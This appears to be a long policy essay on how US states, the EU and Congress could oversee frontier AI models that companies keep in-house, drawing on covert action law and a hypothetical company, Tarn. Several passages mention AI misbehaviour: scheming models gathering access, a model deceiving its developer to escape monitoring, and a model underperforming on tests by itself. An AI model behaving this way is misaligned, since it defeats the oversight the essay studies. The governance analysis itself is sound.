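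A few people could direct a decisive capability before any outsider knew it existed, and this is the danger that most resembles unsupervised covert action. A CIA operation needs officers, lawyers and pilots, any of whom may ask for a presidential finding. With a strong enough model, a few executives might need almost no one's help to break into rivals' networks or run thousands of false accounts.

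*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will appear inside companies first and that some may never leave. A company that automates its own researchers pulls further ahead of its rivals, which gives it a reason to sell and reveal less. A system that covertly pursues its own goals, which is called "scheming", could then gather access and resources while doing the company's research. Alternatively, the company itself could gain power so quickly and secretly that it disrupts democratic institutions. The paper recommends that companies test for scheming before internal use, limit who may use a system, set up internal oversight bodies, describe each system to selected officials before using it, and plan for emergencies with governments. The argument rests mainly on incentives, and the paper concedes that no public evidence shows how carefully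 companies scrutinize their in-house systems.

### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits take effect later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

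The three laws cover "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They exclude powerful models trained with less computing. Most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report that a developer must issue with each new model is not required for one that stays in-house. Stix and colleagues had found that "deploy" in most AI laws and bills could cover internal use, but these states ruled out that reading and wrote separate duties for in-house models.

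The developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally". State officials receive a confidential summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally every three months. California's SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling the state in writing. New York's office must agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois agency apparently must too.

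California gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe one has happened. All three require a report within 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as an incident only if someone dies or is hurt. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and the deception materially raises catastrophic risk.

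New York also requires large developers to register. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires them to identify their owners and contacts but not to list their models. The act applies only to models that developers build, release or run at least partly in New York. Under the act, the state's AI oversight office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for a list of in-house models without a new law. The office is small and got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

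The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from January 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance, including with its in-house duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on company premises. Those limits resemble the ones on Gang of Eight briefings, although the auditor must have technical expertise and produces a signed report. The company then publishes a redacted version of the report within 30 days. The audit tests whether the company followed the law and its own framework, not whether an in-house model is safe.

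### Uses that a company's leaders approve

The summaries to the states need not mention the danger of a few people directing a decisive capability. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A hacking campaign that executives closely supervise does not meet the last of these conditions. A secret effort to swing an election would probably cause no deaths or property damage.

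These laws do little to reveal a crime that a company's own leaders are committing. Legislators could reply that they wrote the laws for accidents and terrorism, and that hacking is already a crime whoever orders it, but a prosecutor has to learn of a crime before charging anyone. The laws also exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If an agency used a company's model in a covert action under a valid finding, the developer could argue that it did not have to disclose the risks of that work to the states.

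State officials must also restrict access to the summaries. California's law lets them pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government but does not expressly mention the internal-use summaries. New York's law covers both. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials notice when a company had told different states different things.

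### The European code

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out how signatories can comply. Following an analysis by Matteo Pistillo, Kwon and Casper think the act probably covers internal deployment in the EU, because it applies to a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use". The act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. They argue that a company speeding up its commercial model development should not qualify for this exemption, but nobody has tested either interpretation.

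Under the code, a developer must give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, Kwon and Casper say, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, plus reports of serious incidents. But elsewhere in their analysis, building a model into a system for the company's own use counts as placing it on the market, which would mean the company owes the detailed report as well. Until regulators settle which reading is correct, companies have a reason to prefer the one that requires less disclosure.

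### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. They found the same three weaknesses in all of them, to varying degrees.

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. The threshold could depend on how many employees use a model, for how long, or how much the company relies on the results. The Senate bill would cover developers of advanced systems generally, but its ban on noncompliant deployment would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody.

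A one-time assessment of an in-house model can quickly become outdated. A company sells a product in distinct versions, but it can change an in-house model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that the company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company can treat each change as too small to disclose. Regular summaries give officials newer information, but only about what the company chose to assess.

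The Senate bill would let the Energy Department request code, training data and the model itself, but to use that power, officials must already know which company has a model worth examining. New York's registry lists the companies but not their models. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site.

They wrote before Illinois passed its law, whose audits partly address their complaint that no US state independently verified what companies reported. The remedies they discuss also have drawbacks. A rule based on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, would cover the right cases but depend on the company's honesty. A threshold based on the computing used to run a model would be easier to check but might miss dangerous systems and include harmless ones. Companies can also fairly object to handing over details of their most valuable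 models, because a leak could help competitors or foreign spies. Banking and nuclear regulators handle comparable secrets, so this risk is more a reason for careful procedures than for withholding the information.

### Federal orders and bills

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and the result amounts to a licensing system. A system built around release gives officials little reason to look at a model that a company never plans to release.

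Three bills before Congress would go further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they would reach in-house use:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that kept its model in-house would not need that approval.
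- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. Its effect on in-house models would depend largely on what the new regulator chose to evaluate.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it has the clearest route to in-house use. Its three sponsors announced an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

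Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. That is a year before the Illinois audits begin. How much this instruction adds will depend on whether the auditors may examine unreleased models.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders access without a law requiring it. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, including Apollo Research, where most of the team behind *AI Behind Closed Doors* worked. Each organization works within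 an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators are in some ways better placed than the Gang of Eight, because they have technical skill and can publish what they find. But unlike bank examiners, who work for the government under a statute, they depend on the company's permission. A company that wanted to hide a project could narrow the scope of their work or end the arrangement. Evaluators also have no general duty to alert an official when they see something alarming.

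### How long a model could run unnoticed

Suppose a large developer sends its regular summary to California on January 1, 2027, and starts using a new frontier model in-house the next day. It also runs the model in New York and Illinois. It has no plans to release the model, and no reportable incident occurs.

The next summaries are due around April 1, 89 days after the company began using the new model. They will cover the model only if the company has assessed it by then. If it finishes the assessment on April 2, it can wait until July 1, day 180, to report it. A company that had told California it would report every six months could delay reporting there for almost a year by finishing its assessment late enough. If a company never considers the use "extensive" and never assesses it, no summary is due.

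| Rule | When officials would hear of the model | What could delay or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| California summaries | About April 1, 2027 | A late assessment, or a slower schedule that the company sets |
| New York and Illinois summaries | About April 1, 2027 | A late assessment, or a slower schedule that the state accepts |
| Illinois audit | 2028 or early 2029 | An auditor hired late in the year, or redactions |
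| EU code | No fixed date | A reading on which an in-house model is not on the market |
| June 2026 federal order | Shortly before release | The company never releases the model |

Officials might learn little even from a prompt summary, since it has to describe the risk but doesn't have to name the model or list its tasks. If the model did something reportable, the 72-hour or 15-day limit would apply only once the company noticed. None of these rules requires notice before internal use begins, whereas a duty modeled on presidential findings would.

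An employee could alert officials sooner. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on any investigation. But Kwon and Casper note that the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That may exclude an engineer who works with the model every day and is the first to see what the company's leaders are using it for.

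## Adapting the covert action finding to undisclosed use of AI

The President must approve a covert action before it starts, but the state and European rules on in-house AI require no similar approval. In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, proposed regulating AI the way Congress regulates covert action. She wrote only about government agencies, but Congress could apply most of her proposal to companies.

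### The AI Determination

Under Deeks's plan, the President could not authorize a security agency to use a high-risk AI tool until he had signed an "AI Determination". She lists the tools she considers most dangerous:

- tools that could start an armed conflict or use nuclear weapons on their own;
- tools that use physical force on their own;
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people; and
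- tools that could cause dangerous international tension if an adversary discovered them.

Deeks reduces this list to a general test. A tool would need a determination if it posed a significant risk of loss of life, or if a leak about it could foreseeably do serious damage to American diplomatic or military relations. Section 3093 uses nearly the same two risks to help the President decide whether a step under an existing finding needs its own notice, while Deeks would use them to decide whether he has to sign a determination at all.

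The test does not quite cover her list. Software that recommends whom to prosecute in Ohio might not endanger lives or foreign relations, so Congress would have to name such tools separately.

The determination would briefly describe the tool and name the agencies allowed to use it. The President would also have to conclude that the tool was necessary to promote national security, that its use would be legal, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. A covert action finding does not require the President to weigh benefits against risks.

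Deeks would have the President notify certain committees shortly after signing and keep them "fully and currently informed" of failures and significant changes. This is weaker than the covert action rule, because an agency could start using a system before Congress heard about it.

She is stricter on domestic politics. Her ban would cover uses intended to influence American politics or opinion, as well as uses with "a high likelihood" of doing so. An agency could not defend a faked video by saying it was aimed at foreigners if the video was almost certain to reach American voters. That removes the main weakness of the intent test in section 3093(f), though officials would have to estimate the likelihood in advance.

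If the President's signature proved too burdensome, Cabinet-level officials could sign for their own agencies and send the determinations to the committees that oversee those agencies. This would still record who decided, though a Secretary of Defense may judge his own department's weapons less strictly than a President would.

Deeks intends the law to cover only uses of AI that existing reporting statutes miss. If the CIA uses AI in a covert action, the President already has to sign a finding for the operation, though the finding need not mention the AI.

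### What the 2025 book adds

Deeks developed the proposal in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The title's outer box is the secrecy around national security work, and the inner one is AI, whose reasoning even its designers often cannot follow.

The book changes her position on nuclear weapons. In 2023 she listed a tool that could use nuclear weapons on its own among those needing a determination, which implies that a President could approve one. The book would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control, according to *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025). The book also proposes a notice requirement like that of the War Powers Resolution for some AI decisions, and a Joint Committee on AI in Congress.

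Rudesill (2021) had already looked to covert action law as a possible model for nuclear weapons law. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* discusses it as a "special statute" and then proposes a Nuclear Forces Control Act that would limit force and spending and require reporting.

In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security preview of her book, Deeks also wrote that if Congress could not agree on a full statute, it should at least require reports on national security AI. She urged the executive branch to set up its own review of high-risk tools whether or not Congress acted, as Presidents Obama and Biden had done for targeted killings and, reportedly, cyber operations.

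In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks's interviewer objected that a President can sign for a targeting system, and Congress can question the officials who run it, without anyone learning why the system chose a particular target. Deeks conceded that Congress probably could not examine the system's reasoning directly. But if members always asked for the system's explanation, agencies would have a reason to use systems that gave one. Congress could also withhold money until a system reached a set level of accuracy.

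The accuracy rule is the better remedy, because Deeks herself warned that a system's explanations may be made up. Officials can measure how often a system misidentifies a target without knowing why it does so.

The book assumes that AI able to match capable people at nearly every mental task is not imminent. That assumption looks less safe at the end of 2026 than when Deeks wrote the book. She told Rozenshtein that such AI would make the problem worse but that many of her remedies would still apply. In a March 2026 lecture summarized by Carnegie Mellon University, she still proposed that the President sign off on high-risk uses.

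### Approval by Congress

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes requiring congressional approval for the government uses of AI most prone to abuse. Congress would first designate "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence work and military deployments at home, and ban AI from them by default. The President would then propose a particular system, describing its safeguards, its users and the changes officials could later make to it. Congress would have to pass an ordinary act to lift the ban for that system.

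O'Keefe argues that soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and fear of prosecution gives them a motive to do so. The threat of prosecution does not deter an AI system built to obey, and one system might eventually do the work of an entire bureaucracy. He concludes that Congress should examine such a system's design as carefully as the Senate examines a nominee to run a department.

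If Congress did nothing, Deeks's plan would let agencies proceed after sending their notices, while O'Keefe's would block every covered system, good or bad. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a serious objection. His plan suits uses of AI that threaten liberty at home and can wait for a vote, but it would be a poor way to approve a defense against an attack already under way.

### Rules on military and intelligence AI in 2026

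The rules that bind security agencies still come mostly from the executive branch. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the department last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), senior officials, including the undersecretary for policy, must approve such weapons before formal development, with some exceptions. Patel objects that the directive does not define "appropriate" or specify who is accountable for an unlawful killing.

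President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 required agencies to keep annual inventories of national security AI with a high impact on rights or safety. President Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This ended the memorandum's inventory requirement unless later policy restores it.

Trump's memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, and it forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. It gives officials 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex.

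The weapons update was still pending in July. That month, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as "semi-autonomous" based solely on doctrine and policy.

The memorandum's process for contract exceptions does resemble a finding. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system the military depends on. An agency head who makes an exception must personally report it in writing to two White House officials within 30 days. The public text sets no such rule for a dangerous use of AI and does not require notice to Congress.

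The contract rules followed a dispute with Anthropic. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, says the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are lawful, and he wants Congress to decide. In the same piece, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

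Congress may put some of these rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense act for 2027 that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of how they select targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). These provisions mostly regulate how a weapon works, and Deeks's determination would add a requirement to name the person who decided to use it.

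### A determination for companies

Each part of sections 3093 and 3094 can be adapted to private developers, although Deeks does not extend her plan to them. In the version below, a company's chief executive signs a determination before the company starts using an unreleased model.

| Part of the covert action rules | Version for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Trigger: hidden government activity to influence conditions abroad | Using a frontier model for real work before outsiders can use it |
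| Signatory: the President | The chief executive, who may not delegate |
| No retroactive approval, with 48 hours to write up an emergency decision | The same, with emergencies limited to cases such as stopping a cyberattack in progress |
| Named agencies, and whether outsiders will take part | The teams, outside partners and other AI systems that may use the model, and their purposes |
| Notice of significant changes | Notice before adding users, purposes or permissions, or after a large gain in ability |
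| Restricted recipients, with written reasons | Normally a federal office and designated committees of Congress, or a small bipartisan group if the company justifies the restriction in writing |
| Review of the restriction every 180 days | New written reasons and a new signature every 180 days |
| Ban on covert action meant to influence US politics | Ban on using the model to influence US politics while hiding the company's role |
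| No money without a finding | No computing power without a signature, beyond a fixed allowance for testing |

Adapting some parts of the finding requires more than changing names. To cover powerful models that fall below the state laws' computing threshold, Congress could include any model that does better on the company's own tests than every model the company sells.

Unlike the President, a company should not be able to restrict notice on its own, because it would nearly always prefer fewer recipients. The small group could receive the determination first and then decide whether the reasons justified keeping it from the others.

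The table adds a new signature to the 180-day review in the U.S. Code because a company's model may change so much in six months that the old signature was for a different system.

The ban on spending without a signed finding is the hardest part to copy. Congress can withhold public money from the CIA, but a company pays for its own computers, so the law would have to punish managers who assigned computing power to a model without a signed finding. If the company rented its computers, the law could also require their owner to ask for proof of a signature. O'Keefe would similarly penalize vendors who willfully help an agency use AI illegally.

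### Sixty days at an invented company

A hypothetical company, Tarn, finishes a model it does not plan to release. On day 0, 40 researchers start using it to design experiments. On day 20, Tarn gives access to 900 employees and to its other AI systems, and lets the model start training runs. On day 60, the chief executive and five aides get a copy that never refuses a request. They use it to plan a campaign against a bill that would regulate the company.

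The table shows what people outside Tarn would learn under different versions of the duty, assuming Tarn sends any advance notice of the first use on day −2.

| Version of the duty | Research, day 0 | Wider access, day 20 | Political strategy, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notice to all recipients | Day −2: the model, its purpose and the research team | Before day 20: the new users and permissions | Before day 60: the executives' access and its purpose |
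| Prior notice to a small group | The same details, to the small group; a general description to the others; review by day 178 | The same details, to the small group | The same details, to the small group |
| Notice "within a few days" | About day 3 | About day 23 | About day 63 |
| "Timely" notice, as the Justice Department read it in 1986 | When Tarn chooses | When Tarn chooses | When Tarn chooses |
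| Prior notice, with research exempt | Nothing | Nothing, if the new users also do research | Before day 60 |
| Signature but no notice | Nothing, though a record exists | Nothing, though a record exists | Nothing, though a record exists |
| State summaries of internal-use risk | Up to about three months later, if Tarn has assessed the model | Perhaps in the same summary | Nothing required |

The version that exempts research looks strict but leads to no disclosure for two months, during which Tarn could have used the model to build a stronger one. The delay of a few days matters more for the politics than for the research, because a vote on the bill might come on day 61.

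The day 60 notice would not settle whether the political use was legal. The ban in the table would apply if the executives used the model to run thousands of accounts posing as voters, but not if Tarn campaigned under its own name.

All these notices depend on what Tarn chooses to write. If the chief executive described the political work as "strategic planning", the recipients would learn only that six executives had an unrestricted model, though that alone should prompt questions. A signed list of users would also help inside the company, even if nobody outside saw it. The engineer asked to set up the executives' copy on day 60 could check the list, see that the executives were not on it, and ask for a new signature, as John McMahon did at the CIA in 1985.

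### Private conduct and the need for permission

A finding gives officials permission they would otherwise lack, but a company can already lawfully run its own software without permission. Requiring companies to sign a similar determination would therefore take a new law making undisclosed use of AI illegal without one. Critics could fairly say that this reverses the usual presumption in favor of private freedom.

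Congress already requires advance notice for some other private work whose dangers outsiders cannot see. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical commercially. Stix and colleagues count new chemicals, new pesticides and dangerous biological agents among the closest comparisons to advanced AI because the harm can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly.

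A signature might restrain a chief executive more than it restrains a President. Since 2002 the chief executives of public companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. They have no equivalent of the immunity that the Supreme Court gave former presidents in 2024. But voters choose the President, while a founder who controls most of a company's shareholder votes may answer to nobody inside the company.

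### The research exception and models that change daily

Research is one of the main things AI companies do with unreleased models, so an exemption for "research" would leave little to report. The exemption for traditional military activities grew similarly because Congress did not define the term in the statute.

O'Keefe, who faces the same problem with government systems, would exempt "testing and development" and define it carefully. For companies, exempting only "testing" would be safer, since developing AI is their business. Tarn is testing the model when it asks the model exam questions to find out what it can do, but its researchers are using the model once they rely on its answers to design the next system.

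The law could also limit an exempt test to a certain number of people, days and computing hours. The chemicals law similarly exempts small quantities made solely for research under a qualified person's supervision. A company could get around the limit by running one test after another, so the limit should cover all tests of a model and its close successors together.

Daily changes are a harder problem. Patel objects that covert action and war powers notices assume separate, identifiable actions, while a military AI system may run in the background all day. Kwon and Casper make a similar point about companies, whose in-house models may direct and modify one another, which makes it hard to tell where one system ends and another begins.

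Requiring notice of every change would overwhelm the recipients. The duty to notify should instead depend on facts that change less often, such as who may use the model, for what purposes, and with which permissions. O'Keefe proposes that Congress list in advance which modifications an agency may make freely, such as security fixes, and which it may not, such as adapting the software to riskier uses. A company's determination could contain a similar list.

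This would still miss a model that became much more capable while its users and permissions stayed the same. To catch this, companies would have to repeat a fixed set of tests, perhaps every month, and report any score above a level stated in the determination. A company could train a model to do badly on those tests, or a model might do so by itself, so someone outside the company should choose some of the questions.

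### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies would object that a determination exposes their most valuable secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. But the Court rejected Monsanto's claim over data the company had submitted knowing how the government might use them. A determination could also leave out most of what rivals want. Tarn would have to say what its model can do and who uses it, but not how it trained the model.

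Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might share information about in-house systems in exchange for access to energy and government help with security. Companies would then get some benefit in return for the risk of sharing, though one that already had enough electricity could decline.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably compelled speech on controversial subjects. A reporting requirement can violate the First Amendment even if the reports are confidential. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities privately give the state their major donors' names, partly because officials made little use of the names.

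These cases favor a short, factual form. Tarn could hardly call it controversial to state that forty researchers use a certain model. Deeks would require the President to sign an opinion that the benefits outweigh the risks. A similar opinion signed by a chief executive would be easier to challenge and would give the recipients less information.

The political ban is the part most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. Companies have a constitutional right to campaign on public issues, so Congress could not simply forbid them to use AI for politics. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) expanded that right but also upheld rules requiring political advertisers to identify themselves. A ban on hiding the company's role could build on that part of the ruling. But the Court has also protected anonymous pamphlets, so the safest ban would cover only deception, such as posing as voters who don't exist.

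Notifying members of Congress also creates a problem, because on day 60 Tarn would be telling them that it was preparing a campaign about a bill they were about to vote on. The form should say that executives have the model for political work and leave out the strategy.

### Recipients who cannot judge what they read

Patel asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate information about AI even if they received it. Past secret briefings on surveillance and interrogation give good reason to doubt that they could.

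Deeks's joint committee would have a permanent staff to provide this expertise. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, cleared experts and secure computers on which members could try out a system. Access to the model matters because the people who write the notice may misunderstand the model. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked, even though they did not use AI, and misdescribed them to a court.

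A statement that a system obeys the law can also conceal many choices from a lawyer who reads it. Deeks described an experiment in which researchers divided 52 programmers into three groups and asked them to write software to enforce a speed limit. The groups had different instructions, such as to follow the letter of the law or its intent. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether two offenses a few miles apart were one violation or two. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers.

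Technical expertise matters less for the question the determination is best suited to answering, which is why particular people have access to a particular model. A member of Congress can ask why six executives have a model that refuses no requests without understanding neural networks.

### When the government is the danger

The federal office receiving these notices would hold a list of the country's most capable unreleased models and the people in charge of them. A President who wanted such a model for his own purposes would know which company to pressure. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to take this risk seriously.

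Sending every notice to members of both parties in Congress at the same time would at least prevent the executive branch from being the only branch that knows. The office should also receive descriptions of models rather than the models themselves, unless a separate rule controls how it uses them.

The determination could even help Congress oversee the government. If an agency secretly used Tarn's model, Tarn would have to name the agency as a user. If the work was part of a covert action, Tarn could send that page only to the intelligence committees, which should already have been notified of a finding. If they had not been, they would know to ask. The committees now depend almost entirely on the executive branch for such information.

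None of this would work if the President and the company agreed to hide the arrangement. Patel doubts that AI companies will restrain security agencies, because the companies are pushing the government to adopt their products. Deeks places some hope in whistleblowers inside the companies, who would have a stronger case if the law required a signature and they could show that it was missing.

### Licensing, audits and resident inspectors

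A license requirement can stop a company from acting, unlike a notice requirement, because someone else has to agree before the work begins. Kwon and Casper cite drug companies, which must submit detailed clinical trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. If Tarn had needed a license, an official could have refused the wider access on day 20.

But a licensing office would also decide which companies could advance, so a government that wanted to favor its friends would gain far more from licensing than from a list of notices. Licensing would also slow harmless research, whereas Tarn could start work the day it sent a notice. The case for a license is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, for example if Tarn wanted to let a model train its successors without supervision.

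An auditor with access to Tarn's computing records could compare them with its signed determinations and find large jobs that nobody had signed for, which no notice would reveal. But an annual audit, like the one Illinois will require, might not find the day 60 project until many months after the vote on the bill. Audits would therefore deter false determinations better than they would prevent the harm.

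Resident inspectors, like those at nuclear plants, can see events as they happen. An inspector at Tarn could notice the executives' copy on day 60 even if the company had reported nothing or had mislabeled the use. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI have part of this access, but only with the companies' permission.

An AI company would be harder to inspect than a reactor. The executives' project would use a tiny share of Tarn's computers and might look like any other job, and an inspector who worked among the staff for years could come to trust them too much. A signed determination would make the search easier, because an inspector with the list of permitted users would only need to check whether anyone else was using the model.
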